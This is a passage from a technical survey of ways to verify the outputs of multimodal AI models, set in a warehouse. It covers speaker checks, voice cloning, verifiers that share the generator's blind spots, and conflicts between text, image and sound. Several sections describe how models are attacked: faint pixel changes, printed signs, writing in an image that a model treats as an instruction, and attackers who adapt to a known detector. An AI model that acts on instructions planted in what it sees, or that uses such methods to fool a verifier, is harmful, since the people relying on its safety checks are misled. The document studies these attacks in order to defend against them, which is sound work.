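The text-only model was trained on Fisher conversations, and it improved the labels on that set but made them worse on the other two. The paper reports that SEAL improves on the diarizer by 24% to 43%, although the format in the table achieves only 13% on CALLHOME. An earlier, specialised model that also used the acoustic scores did about as well as SEAL, with results of 2.14, 4.03 and 2.20. This suggests that acoustic evidence matters more than the size of the language model.

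*From Who Said What to Who They Are* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, September 2025) describes a method that sends only doubtful passages to a language model. The method computes an embedding for each passage and finds the ten most similar passages in the same recording. A passage is doubtful if most of those ten have a different speaker label. The language model then reads the conversation around the doubtful passage and suggests a speaker. If the model is confident enough, its suggestion counts as one of three votes, along with the original label and the label of the similar passages.

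They tested the method on ten recordings of home-care visits and measured the diarization error rate, which is the total speech time that a system misses, invents or assigns to the wrong person, as a share of all speech. The full method reduced it from 23.05% to 16.19%, but the re-checking contributed very little. About 5 of the 6.9 points came from a further step, in which the language model read the whole transcript and merged labels that seemed to belong to one person. The diarizer had often given one speaker two labels, for example when somebody moved away from the microphone. Another 1.4 points came from running speech recognition again where the transcript and the diarizer disagreed about whether anyone was speaking. Accepting the language model's answer on every doubtful passage slightly increased the share of speech assigned to the wrong person, from 8.24% to 8.47%.

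Merging labels works well when speakers say very different things, as a nurse, a patient and a son might. In meetings between colleagues with similar roles, a smaller language model raised the error rate of one diarizer from 18.9% to 20.7%. Warehouse workers also talk about the same belts and pallets, so the layer should merge two of their labels only if the voices match too.

*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets participants correct the remaining errors during a meeting. Each participant first records a few seconds of speech. After every ten utterances, the system shows a short summary of who said what, and anyone can object, for example by saying that Rosa, not Sara, raised a certain risk. A language model then finds the sentence and changes its speaker label. If the corrected passage lasts between 5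 and 20 seconds, the system also stores it as a new sample of Rosa's voice.

On 16 recorded meetings from the AMI collection, the share of speech credited to the wrong person fell from 22.05% to 10.43%, a drop of 52.68%. The parts contributed very unequally:

| | Speech credited to the wrong person |
|---|---|
| Original system | 22.05% |
| Splitting passages that contain several voices | 17.33% |
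| Splitting, plus corrected labels | 17.67% |
| Splitting, plus new voice samples | 12.55% |
| All three | 10.43% |

Correcting labels without storing new samples gave no gain over splitting alone. The new samples helped most, probably because they came from moments when the system had failed and captured the meeting's acoustics.

GPT-4o simulated the users in this test, writing objections with the correct transcript in hand. In a manual check, 78.9% of its corrections were accurate. In a small trial with a simpler prototype, three of the researchers took a median of 18.5 seconds to make a correction. That is far too slow for a stop order, but safety staff could use the method when they review the day's orders. They should listen to a passage before adding it to Ana's samples, because a mistaken correction would add somebody else's voice to them.

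### Lips and faces

In video, the layer can also check whose lips are moving. It detects the faces in each frame and links them into face tracks, each of which follows one person over time. *VocalEyes* (2026), a captioning system for augmented reality, measures how far each mouth is open:

mouth aspect ratio = (left gap + centre gap + right gap) / (3 × mouth width)

The gaps are the distances between the upper and lower lip at three points. Dividing them by the width makes faces at different distances comparable. The system checks for changes over ten frames, since someone whose mouth stays open may be yawning. This check requires the clip's original frame rate.

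Lip movement alone can't distinguish talking from chewing, so other methods also use the sound. *LRW-Persian* (2025) collects clips of spoken words using TalkNet, a model that scores each face track by how well the face and the sound match over time. *Face-Voice Association for Audiovisual Active Speaker Detection in Egocentric Recordings* (2025) uses a whole utterance to estimate how likely the voice is to belong to each visible person.

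A match between lips and sound shows that the person in the yellow vest is speaking. To identify that person as Ana, the layer still needs her voice sample, a face match or a badge reading. If the face and the voice point to different people, it shouldn't pass on either name until it has resolved the conflict.

Warehouse cameras often won't show enough of the face. *VocalEyes* ignores faces less than 50 pixels across, and in a frame where a vest is 60 pixels wide, the face above it is probably 20 to 25 pixels wide. Speakers also turn away, wear masks or stand outside the frame. *Beyond Visible Speakers* (2026) compared a face-based detector with one that uses a registered voice sample when no face is visible. On four test sets, the voice-based detector had an average precision (a summary of precision and recall over all thresholds) of 60% to 82%, compared with 36% to 59% for the face-based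 one.

### Cloned voices

A voice match can't rule out a clone. Current systems can imitate a person from a small sample of speech, and King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes speaker verification as highly vulnerable to such attacks. In their test, Lee and colleagues kept a cloned sentence only if its cosine similarity to the real speaker was above 0.7. That score would be enough for Vispute and colleagues' system to accept a match, although thresholds aren't directly comparable between embedding models.

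Spoofing detectors look for traces of artificial speech instead of comparing voices. Their results depend heavily on the test. The detector in *Teffic-Audio* (July 2026) had an equal error rate of 1.45% over 14 established test sets. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, July 2026) tested eight other detectors, as published and without retraining, on speech from ten recent generators. The best had an equal error rate of 29%, and four had rates of 47% or more, where guessing would give 50%. On Seed-VC, a program that converts one person's speech into another's voice, the lowest rate was 41%.

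*Teffic-Audio* wasn't among the eight, so it might have done better. But the gap fits King's view that unfamiliar generators are a fundamental problem for detectors. Ordinary audio processing also affects detection. When Sharma and Wang compressed the artificial clips as MP3 files, the best detector's error rate rose from 27% to 48%. Adding white noise lowered the error rate to as little as 17%, but they processed only the artificial clips, so the detector may have been responding to the noise itself.

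King also points out that every detector flags some genuine speech as fake. A plant therefore shouldn't ignore a stop order just because the detector flags it. For a restart, the plant can require a button press or a badge as well as the voice, so that a cloned voice alone can't start a belt.

### Storing voice samples

The check requires the warehouse to keep a sample or an embedding of Ana's voice. She can't change her voice after a breach, as she could a password. A stolen recording could also help somebody clone her voice. Storing only the embedding reduces the risk of cloning, but embeddings from different networks aren't comparable, so Ana would have to record a new sample whenever the warehouse changed its model.

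Removing the speaker's name doesn't make a voice sample anonymous. Lee and colleagues note in their ethics statement that a recognisable voice can reveal who somebody is, and that a licence to use a recording doesn't mean the speaker has consented to having their voice cloned. They didn't have that consent from the people in their recordings, so they restrict the cloned audio to approved research and remove a person's entries on request.

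The law may treat a voice sample more strictly than an ordinary recording. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to biometric data used to identify a person, and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get a written release before collecting a voiceprint. European regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse a request from their employer, so a signed consent form may not be enough.

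A plant can limit the problem by enrolling only the few people who may give orders, and by offering a badge or a button to anyone who declines to enroll. It should delete a person's voice sample when they leave or lose that authority. The layer still has to compute embeddings for other voices near the belts, including visitors', but it can discard them right after the comparison.

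## Errors and attacks that fool both the model and its verifier

A verifier catches more errors when it fails on different claims from the generator. Suppose the generator makes 1,000 claims and 100 of them are false. A verifier that misses 20% of the false claims lets 20 errors through (2% of all claims). If the verifier shares the generator's blind spots, it might miss 60% and let 60 errors through (6% of all claims).

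The same verifier can have different recall figures because its recall depends on which model made the errors. Its recall on a public test, where other models made the false claims, may be much higher than its recall on the errors of a generator used in a warehouse. If poor light makes that generator mistake a stack of pallets for a forklift, a verifier trained on similar pictures may make the same mistake and confirm the claim.

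The main options differ in how much they share with the generator:

| Verifier | What it shares with the generator | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| The generator, asked again | Everything | A narrower question or a closer view |
| A probe of the generator's internal states | The same processing of the image | Signs of doubt that the text doesn't show |
| Another general model | Often similar training data, sometimes the same image encoder | A separate look at the image |
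| A specialist detector | Sometimes a related image encoder | A narrower task, with a box as evidence |
| A group of verifiers | Whatever its members share with the generator | Several separate looks |

### Asking the generator again

In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

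The researchers then gave each model wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were, the odds that a model accepted its own errors were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

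A model can misread the same picture twice, even when its first answer is hidden. Jin and colleagues had models solve each question again without seeing their first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the models repeated the error or gave a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. Used as a verifier, this method accepted about 90% of wrong answers, which is worse than asking the model to judge the answer.

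A narrower question helped more. The researchers' method, MirageCheck, uses the same model in separate conversations:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. It then writes a neutral question about a visible detail that would distinguish the two answers.
2. The model answers the new question from the image, without seeing either of the earlier answers.
3. The model decides which answer this observation supports. The method keeps the first answer only if the observation supports it.

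If the two answers were "forklift" and "stack of pallets", the new question might be whether the object has wheels. In the paper's results table, MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers on average, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. (The abstract gives a smaller difference, 14.6 points.) But the table also implies that MirageCheck rejected about 38% of correct answers, compared with 16% for a plain self-check, so it is too unreliable to use alone.

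Self-checks can also make a system less accurate if it uses them to revise its answers. Over five rounds of checking and revising, plain self-checks lowered average accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had passed the model's own check. MirageCheck prevented the decline but barely raised accuracy, ending at 41.3%.

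Medical images are an especially hard test. Five of the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on everyday pictures. It is also easier to judge whether an object is present than to answer most medical questions. In *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026), a model describes a photograph and then answers "Is there a …?" for each object it mentioned. LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 44% to 62% of the objects they had invented, and their confidence separated real objects from invented ones with an AUC of 90% to 95%. However, they were about as confident in the invented objects they confirmed as in real ones, so no confidence threshold could separate the two.

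A closer view can give the generator information it lacked the first time. In *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B enlarged crops of areas that had received little attention from the model whenever its answer seemed uncertain. This lowered its hallucination rate by 9.8 percentage points. They tested only this model, and the method can't correct confident errors, because only uncertain answers trigger another look.

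### Reading the generator's internal states

A probe of the generator's internal states can detect uncertainty that doesn't appear in the finished text, but like the probes of Whisper, it doesn't re-examine the input.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found in *HaloProbe* that a generator's attention to the image while it names an object can be a misleading sign of whether the object is real. In descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention was higher on average for real objects than for invented ones. But attention falls as a description gets longer, and invented objects tend to appear late. At the same position in the text, attention was mostly as high for invented objects as for real ones, or higher.

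HaloProbe therefore uses detailed attention patterns, the generator's confidence, the object's position in the text and how often the text mentions it. Its AUC on LLaVA-1.5-7B was 93.5%. Its reported recall of 95.8% is the share of real objects that it accepted. Together with its accuracy of 90.0% and precision of 92.5%, this implies that it caught only about 60% of the invented objects. Calling every object real would have given an accuracy of about 84%.

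Much of HaloProbe's benefit comes from information about position and repetition in the text. When Zohrabi and colleagues used the probe to remove invented objects, an average of 19.4% of descriptions still contained one. That rose to 36.1% without the position and repetition information, but only to 22.0% without the detailed attention patterns. Position probably reveals much less in a two-sentence warehouse report than in a long description, so a builder would need to train and test the probe on the plant's own reports.

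FaithSCAN, a probe that labels answers to questions about images, can do badly on unfamiliar data. When Tong and colleagues trained and tested it on the same dataset, its AUC ranged from 69% to 83% across three generators, but the range fell to 39% to 76% when they tested it on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. An AUC below 50% means the probe tended to rank true answers as more suspicious than false ones. Even on familiar data, asking Qwen3-VL-8B whether its own answer was true worked better than FaithSCAN on two of three datasets.

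Training labels are another source of shared errors. A larger Qwen model labelled FaithSCAN's training answers by comparing them with reference answers. It agreed with people on 95% to 99% of a small sample, but it accepted "at least 6 pages" where the correct number was 8. A probe trained on such labels may learn to overlook counting errors.

A probe can still catch errors that a direct question misses. Wang and Lai combined a probe with the direct question "Is there a …?" and had the system refuse about 20% of the objects that Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned when describing 500 photographs. The counts below leave out cases that the standard scoring program wrongly treats as invented objects, such as the colour orange.

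| Check | Invented objects remaining | Real objects lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 313 | 0 |
| Probe only | 121 | 89 |
| Question only | 84 | 58 |
| Both | 67 | 47 |

The combination did better on both measures, but most of the improvement came from the question. On a second set of images, the benefit of adding the probe was small enough to be due to chance.

### Another model or a specialist detector

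Using a different general model as the verifier avoids a model's tendency to accept its own errors, and the verifier may fail on different inputs from the first model. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as verifiers of work by AI agents. On average, only 16.1% of their errors overlapped on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

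The overlap may be greater for claims about images, which these tasks did not involve. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* found that models that fail the same visual task usually fail for the same reason. The two findings are compatible if models usually fail on different inputs but make the same mistakes on the hardest ones. In that case, a second model would catch many ordinary errors but few errors on the hardest inputs.

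Two models with different names can have the same image encoder. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), the open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use a version of CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, while Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL each use a different one. If the generator is a LLaVA model, Qwen2.5-VL is therefore a better verifier than OpenFlamingo. Builders often can't find out which encoder a closed model uses, so they have to measure how often the generator and verifier make the same errors.

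A specialist detector isn't necessarily independent either. SSAV uses the detector OWL-ViT to check generators including LLaVA-1.5, but OWL-ViT and LLaVA-1.5's image encoder are both based on CLIP. Sometimes the most independent check doesn't involve a vision model. If the warehouse's forklifts carry radio tags, a tag reading can confirm that one is nearby even when the picture is misleading.

### OmniHallu's comparison

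Yang and colleagues compared several of these options on the same claims. In the simplest version, a single model judged the claims. UNIHD adds tools such as an object detector but works only with images, and OmniHallu adds its panel and final judge. The main results use GPT-5.2 as the judge, but a separate test used GPT-4.1, which was also used for the other two image results.

| Macro F1 | Image descriptions | Video descriptions | Audio descriptions |
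|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 76.91 | 70.12 | 66.28 |
| UNIHD with GPT-4.1 | 78.88 | – | – |
| OmniHallu with GPT-4.1 | 78.44 | 71.83 | 67.56 |
| OmniHallu with GPT-5.2 | 82.95 | 77.14 | 74.11 |

The best single model was GPT-4.1 for images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B for video and Qwen2-Audio-7B for sound. On images, OmniHallu's lead of about 4 points over UNIHD disappears when both use GPT-4.1, so the improvement comes from the stronger judge rather than the panel. On video and audio, OmniHallu with GPT-4.1 still leads the single models by 1.3 to 1.7 points. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence for their design, but those single models didn't use GPT-4.1, so the stronger judge could explain part of that lead too.

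The test also provides little evidence about independence. For each medium, four models wrote the descriptions, and three of them are also on the panel. Each panel member therefore judged some of its own errors, and Jin and colleagues found that models tend to accept their own errors. The results don't separate these cases from the rest. A panel without the generator might do better than the results in the table, or the system might do worse on a generator whose errors are unlike any in the test.

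### Why voting can't remove shared errors

Suppose three verifiers each miss 20 of 100 false claims, and the layer accepts a claim if at least two of them support it. If their errors are independent, the vote misses only about 10 of the false claims:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Now suppose that 15 of the 100 false claims mislead all three verifiers, for example because the picture shows a realistic cardboard cut-out of a person. Each verifier also misses 5 of the other 85, independently of the others. Each still has a recall of 80%, but the vote misses about 16 false claims: the 15 shared ones and about one more. Adding more verifiers with the same weakness can't bring the number below 15.

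A stricter rule that flags a claim if any verifier rejects it would eliminate almost all the independent misses, but it would still pass the 15 shared errors and would raise more false alarms. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting can't correct an error that every panel member makes.

A standard formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra checks:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

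Here n is the number of checks and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) applied this formula to a verifier that marked eight answers to the same maths question. The correlation was 0.53, so the eight results were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of checks would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.53, or about 1.9, independent checks.

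That study used text and a single verifier, so its correlation doesn't apply directly to a panel of verifiers checking images. But the correlation varied with the type of answer, from almost zero for units of measurement to 0.69 for some answers with a more complex structure. Image verifiers might also make different mistakes about colour but the same ones about hidden objects. A builder should therefore measure shared errors separately for each type of claim, then decide whether the extra errors another verifier would catch justify its price.

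### Disturbed images and sounds

Someone may also cause a shared error on purpose. In an adversarial attack, the attacker alters a picture with a pattern too faint for a person to notice, causing a model to describe something else.

Tiny changes to an image can mislead a model because its image encoder turns a very large number of colour values into a numerical representation. A picture 336 pixels square has about 339,000 of these values, and many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the result. Encoders trained on similar pictures and captions learn to respond to similar features, so a pattern made with one public encoder can mislead another model, even if the attacker has no access to that model. If the generator and the verifier both respond to the pattern, the verifier may confirm the generator's false description.

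Using different encoders reduces this risk but does not remove it. In a preliminary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), altered images misled CLIP 82% of the time and three other encoders 39% to 52% of the time. An attacker can also design images to mislead several encoders at once. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on images designed to mislead a group of five vision models. No colour value in these images is changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

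Size doesn't protect a model either. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that neither higher image resolution nor a larger language model made vision-language models more robust. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) cites success rates near 100% for attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both models, so these rates may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

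Faint additions to a recording can mislead speech recognisers for similar reasons. Checking one version of Whisper against another is likely to be a poor defence here too. A cloned voice attacks the speaker check more directly, by imitating the voice the check is meant to recognise. Most work on the defences described below concerns images, and the results may not carry over to sound.

### Text inside the image

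An attacker can mislead a vision-language model by putting up a sign, without altering any pixels. These models learn from pictures that contain writing, and they often rely on the writing to decide what an object is. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, describes an early experiment in which CLIP identified objects by a handwritten label instead of their appearance. It also cites SCAM, a collection of such images that lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

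In the warehouse, a box labelled "forklift parts" might lead both the generator and the verifier to report a forklift, even though nobody meant to mislead them. A larger model doesn't necessarily avoid this, since the weakness in CLIP persists across model sizes. When someone adds misleading text deliberately, it can also be hard for people to notice. *Not What You Asked For* describes a method for placing such text where it looks natural in the scene, and the method also worked in physical environments.

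*QuISE* (2026) explains that models can also treat text in a picture as an instruction. A verifier asked whether anybody is near a forklift should report what the picture shows, even if a notice in the frame says to report an empty area. Telling the verifier to treat writing in the picture as part of the scene is a sensible precaution, but the verifier still has to read that writing and may follow it anyway.

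*Dyslexify* (2025) switches off the attention heads in CLIP that pass on information about text. This improved results by up to 22.06% on pictures with misleading labels and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 1%. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the modified model is a poor choice for reading a load plate. A checking layer could use the modified encoder to check objects and a separate text reader to check numbers. It could also cover the writing in a copy of the frame and search again. If it no longer finds the "forklift" after covering the word on the box, it should not count the first result as evidence.

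### Regenerating the image

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, proposed a different test for disturbed images. It works in three steps:

1. The generator describes the image.
2. A text-to-image model draws a new picture from the description.
3. One or more image encoders compare the new picture with the original. If the similarity is below a threshold, the method flags the original as a possible attack.

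If a perturbed photograph of a forklift makes the model describe a dog, a picture generated from that description will show a dog and look very different from the original. In one test with the captioning model BLIP, the average similarity between the original and generated pictures was 0.71 for clean images and 0.48 for perturbed ones.

This was compared with other defences on equal numbers of clean and disturbed images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. JailGuard and DPS alter the image slightly, such as by filtering or cropping it, and check whether the model's response changes. A disturbance fitted to the exact pixels may stop working on an altered copy, while a real forklift usually remains recognisable. The vote flags an image if five models give clearly different responses. The table shows the results over 12 combinations of model and attack, and separately for MiniGPT-4,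 the hardest model for MirrorCheck.

| Defence | Range of accuracy | Accuracy on MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of five models | 57–70% | 57% |
| Altered copies (JailGuard) | 79–89% | 85% |
| Cropped copies (DPS) | 81–95% | 85% |
| MirrorCheck | 66–98% | 66% |
| MirrorCheck with random choices | 67–99% | 67% |

The five-model vote did worst, although it seems to offer the most independence. Models can describe the same clean picture differently, which causes false alarms, and a disturbance can affect several of them in the same way. MirrorCheck did best on most of the models, but altered copies were clearly better on MiniGPT-4 and OpenFlamingo. Using altered copies is also simpler because it doesn't need a second model to draw a picture. However, a crop or blur can hide a small real object, so a changed answer doesn't prove there was an attack.

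MirrorCheck is less useful for checking individual claims. "A worker stands beside a forklift" fits many pictures, and the text-to-image model has to add the background, the camera angle and the worker's clothes. An attack that changes one detail, such as the number on a load plate, may barely affect the overall similarity. The method is also slow for a safety check. Fares and colleagues needed about 15 seconds per image, and *VLMShield* (2026) later measured 3.19 seconds.

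### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that were not designed to evade the defence, so the accuracies in the table don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who tries to evade them. An attacker who knows that the layer compares altered copies can look for a disturbance that survives the alterations. Someone who knows which two models the layer uses can try to mislead both.

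Fares and colleagues tested the randomized version of MirrorCheck against an attacker who knew the method fully. For each image, this version picks the text-to-image model and the comparison encoders at random and adds a little noise to the encoders' internal values. The attacker knows all the possible choices but has to find a change to the image that works against all of them. Detection accuracy was about 95% with three encoders at the lower noise levels, and above 98% in most settings with seven or more. With one encoder and the most noise, it was only 71%.

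The test used only ten pairs of images and targets, with one captioning model. Even catching all ten attacks would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The result suggests that random choices make an attack harder, but the test was too small to rely on where safety is at stake.

Later work tests detectors on a wider range of attacks. The 2026 paper on sparse autoencoders notes that earlier detectors, including MirrorCheck, had not been tested on the latest attacks or unfamiliar types of image. Its own detector, SAEgis, learns which of a model's internal features become active on images altered by an attack. The researchers set its threshold to flag about 2% of clean images. When SAEgis used signals from several layers of the model, its precision and recall mostly stayed above 90% even when it was trained on one type of image and tested on another. The types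 included everyday photographs and medical scans.

The detector did much worse on attacks it hadn't seen when it used the layer connecting the image encoder to the language model, but it still did well when it used an early layer of the encoder. A defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so combining layers is safer than choosing the one that did best in a test. None of the paper's three test settings includes an attacker who knows the detector.

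Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare an image's scores for many general descriptions with the pattern that clean images produce. They also measure how much slight alterations to the image change those scores. Their detector kept much of its performance on unfamiliar attacks, and they examined attackers who adapt to it. They describe the detector as a complement to other signals.

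The right precautions depend on what an attacker can reach. To alter the pixels in the warehouse, an attacker would usually have to get into the camera or its connection to the layer, so securing those protects against more attacks than any single detector does. Text is the more realistic threat there, because an attacker only has to print a sign and put it on a wall. When a company accepts photographs from strangers, as with insurance claims, the sender controls every pixel. The company should therefore treat agreement between two models as weak evidence and have a person look at the original before it pays a large claim.

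## When text, image and sound disagree

Text, images and sound can contradict each other even when nobody has tampered with them. Suppose a model-generated warehouse report includes a reversing alarm, the image shows a forklift backing up, and the recording contains no alarm. The model may have hallucinated the alarm, the microphone may have failed, or the alarm may be broken.

The right response depends on the cause:

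| Situation | In the warehouse clip | What the layer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | Ana says "stop belt ten", and the report says "two" | Reject the claim |
| One input is damaged | A squealing conveyor drowns out the belt number | Return "cannot tell" or use another microphone |
| The inputs truly differ | Ana gives the order over a loudspeaker from the office, and the only worker in view isn't speaking | Keep both facts, and don't credit the order to the worker |
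| The verifier favours one input | The forklift's alarm is broken, but the verifier reports one because the picture shows the forklift reversing | Check the sound again without the picture |

In a dubbed film, for example, the picture and soundtrack really do differ because the lips and the voice belong to different people, but neither input is faulty.

Unlike a single verdict on the whole clip, separate checks on each input can distinguish these situations. A volume measurement and a speech detector help show whether the recording is usable. If the verifier reports an alarm when given the picture but not when given only the sound, that report probably came from the picture. If both inputs are clear and still differ, the difference is probably in the scene itself.

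### When models follow the text instead of the recording

A verifier often receives the claim as text alongside the recording, so a model that favours text over sound will tend to approve false claims. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) measured this preference for text, known as text dominance, with a test called ALME.

ALME has 57,602 cases in eight languages. Each combines a short recording of natural speech with a transcript that differs from it in one element: a number, an adjective, a time, or a "not" added or removed. The model then chooses between two answers, one that fits the recording and one that fits the transcript. The instructions warn that the transcript may be wrong and tell the model to answer from the recording. The score is:

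text dominance ratio = answers that follow the text / (answers that follow the text + answers that follow the recording)

| Model | Correct answers from the recording alone | Text dominance, recording and altered transcript | Text dominance, Whisper's transcript in place of the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% | 0.9% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% | – |
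| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% | – |

Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the recording alone, so poor speech recognition can't explain its result. Gemini followed the altered transcript much more often in Chinese (31.8% of cases) than in English (8.1%), as did GPT-4o (42.8% in Chinese and 11.3% in English).

For the last column, Billa had Whisper transcribe each recording separately, then gave the model two competing texts. This baseline includes only the 93.3% of cases in which Whisper got the changed element right, so it measures how well a model chooses between two texts but leaves out Whisper's mistakes. Counting every excluded case as wrong would bring the rate to about 8% for either model, which is half of Gemini's rate with the recording and a third of GPT-4o's.

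The wording of the instructions changed the result as well. Billa tried four versions with Gemini on the English and Japanese cases:

| Instruction | Text dominance |
|---|---|
| The transcript may contain errors | 19.0% |
| Completely ignore the transcript | 7.9% |
| Somebody deliberately corrupted the transcript | 3.8% |
| The transcript may contain errors; transcribe the recording, then answer | 33.0% |

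Transcribing first raised the rate by 14 percentage points. Billa suggests that this step made the model rely more on text. The model also had the altered transcript in its context while writing its own, which made copying easy.

Warning the model that the text was corrupted worked best, but every transcript in this comparison was wrong. In a verification layer, most claims are true, and the same warning could make the verifier reject true claims. A builder would need to measure how often that happens before using the warning.

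Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones understand speech better. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.588 on reasoning tasks when given audio and 0.589 when given correct transcripts. But those tasks contained no contradictory text, so the scores don't show whether newer models still favor text when it conflicts with audio.

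Better speech recognition may not be enough to stop audio models from following text that contradicts a recording. *Beyond Text Following* (2026) compared the preferences of five audio models with and without the text. In 64.1% of conflicts, the model favoured the recording's answer when given only the recording, but the text's answer when given both.

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ALME with synthetic speech and examined the internals of two open models. When they disabled the parts of Qwen2-Audio that mattered most for processing the text, the share of answers that followed the recording rose from 33–44% to 67–85%, depending on the type of change. The model had therefore retained the information from the recording. Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 70% of cases when the text came last, but in only about half when the recording came last. Ultravox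 favoured the text in either order, so changing the order isn't a general remedy.

### Checking without seeing the claim

These results suggest that the verifier should not see the claim while it examines the input. In this method, called blind verification, the verifier receives only the raw input and a neutral request, such as "Write down every word in this recording". A separate model call, or ordinary code, then compares its reply with the claim. The second transcript and the second reading of a number described earlier are examples of this method.

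To give a rough idea of the benefit, the table applies ALME's rates to a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims about spoken words, 100 of them false.

| Check | False claims passed | True claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini receives the recording and the claim | 17 | 20 |
| Whisper transcribes, and a program compares | At most 7 | 60 |
| Gemini answers from the recording alone | 3 | 25 |

The blind check with Gemini passes far fewer false claims and flags only slightly more true ones. With Whisper, the check also passes fewer false claims, but it triples the false alarms because each Whisper mistake can contradict a true claim. A blind check therefore needs an accurate recogniser. Whisper got the changed element right in 96.1% of English recordings but only 84.8% of Chinese ones.

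Results in practice would differ somewhat. ALME had the model choose between two possible answers, which is easier than answering an open question. The 20 wrongly flagged claims come from a prompt without the warning about errors, and including it might have raised that number.

Noise is another reason to transcribe separately. Billa found in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) that speech models mostly behave like a speech recogniser followed by a language model. They did better than such a pair on clean recordings, but this advantage reversed by up to 7.6% when the noise was as loud as the speech, as it can easily be in a loading bay.

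Blind verification requires an extra call, and a recogniser that hasn't seen the report is more likely to mishear unusual words, for example writing "rich truck" for "reach truck". The layer can reduce these errors by supplying the site's vocabulary and the full list of belt numbers, which don't reveal what the report says.

An open description may also leave out the detail the claim is about. A narrower question, such as "Which belt does the speaker name?", solves this but implies that somebody named a belt. If nobody spoke, the question could lead the model to invent an answer, so the speech detector should run first.

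A transcript also keeps only the words. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tests models on cases where the text and the voice conflict, such as a sincere sentence spoken in a sarcastic tone, or a recording of a woman paired with text that calls the speaker male. If a driver mutters "Great, stop the belt again", the transcript doesn't show whether this is an order or a complaint. For claims about tone or identity, the verifier has to examine the audio itself, still without seeing the claim.

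Separating perception from judgement may also help some models much more than others. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026) has a model perceive the inputs before it infers an answer. On OmniBench, a test that combines pictures, sound and text, this raised Qwen3-Omni's overall score by 1.0 point, from 51.6% to 52.6%, and OmniVinci's by 11.5 points. OmniBench tests general understanding rather than conflicts between inputs, so the method could help more when a claim is false.

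### When models follow the picture instead of the sound

Even when the text is hidden, a verifier that receives the whole video may use the picture to answer questions about the sound. In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly reported sound in every original clip but detected the silence in only 13.4% of muted clips. It accepted 93.6% of original soundtracks as matching the picture, but detected the mismatch in only 18.3% of clips with soundtracks taken from another video.

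Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*, found the same weakness with AV-ConfuseBench. They muted one instrument in videos of several people playing, told the models that some instrument was missing from the sound, and asked whether the muted instrument was audible. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered "no" 68.5% of the time, and three open models did so less than 10% of the time. The test has only 73 questions, and the right answer is always "no", so a model biased towards "yes" will score badly whatever it detects in the sound.

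Models may also answer when the relevant input is missing. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) tested this in *MMA-Bench* by replacing the soundtrack with silence and asking which sound was in the video. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite still chose the original sound in 59.2% of cases, presumably because the picture showed what had made it. When the soundtrack came from another video, the model's accuracy on sound questions fell to almost zero. A checking layer should therefore confirm that the file contains sound before asking a model to identify it.

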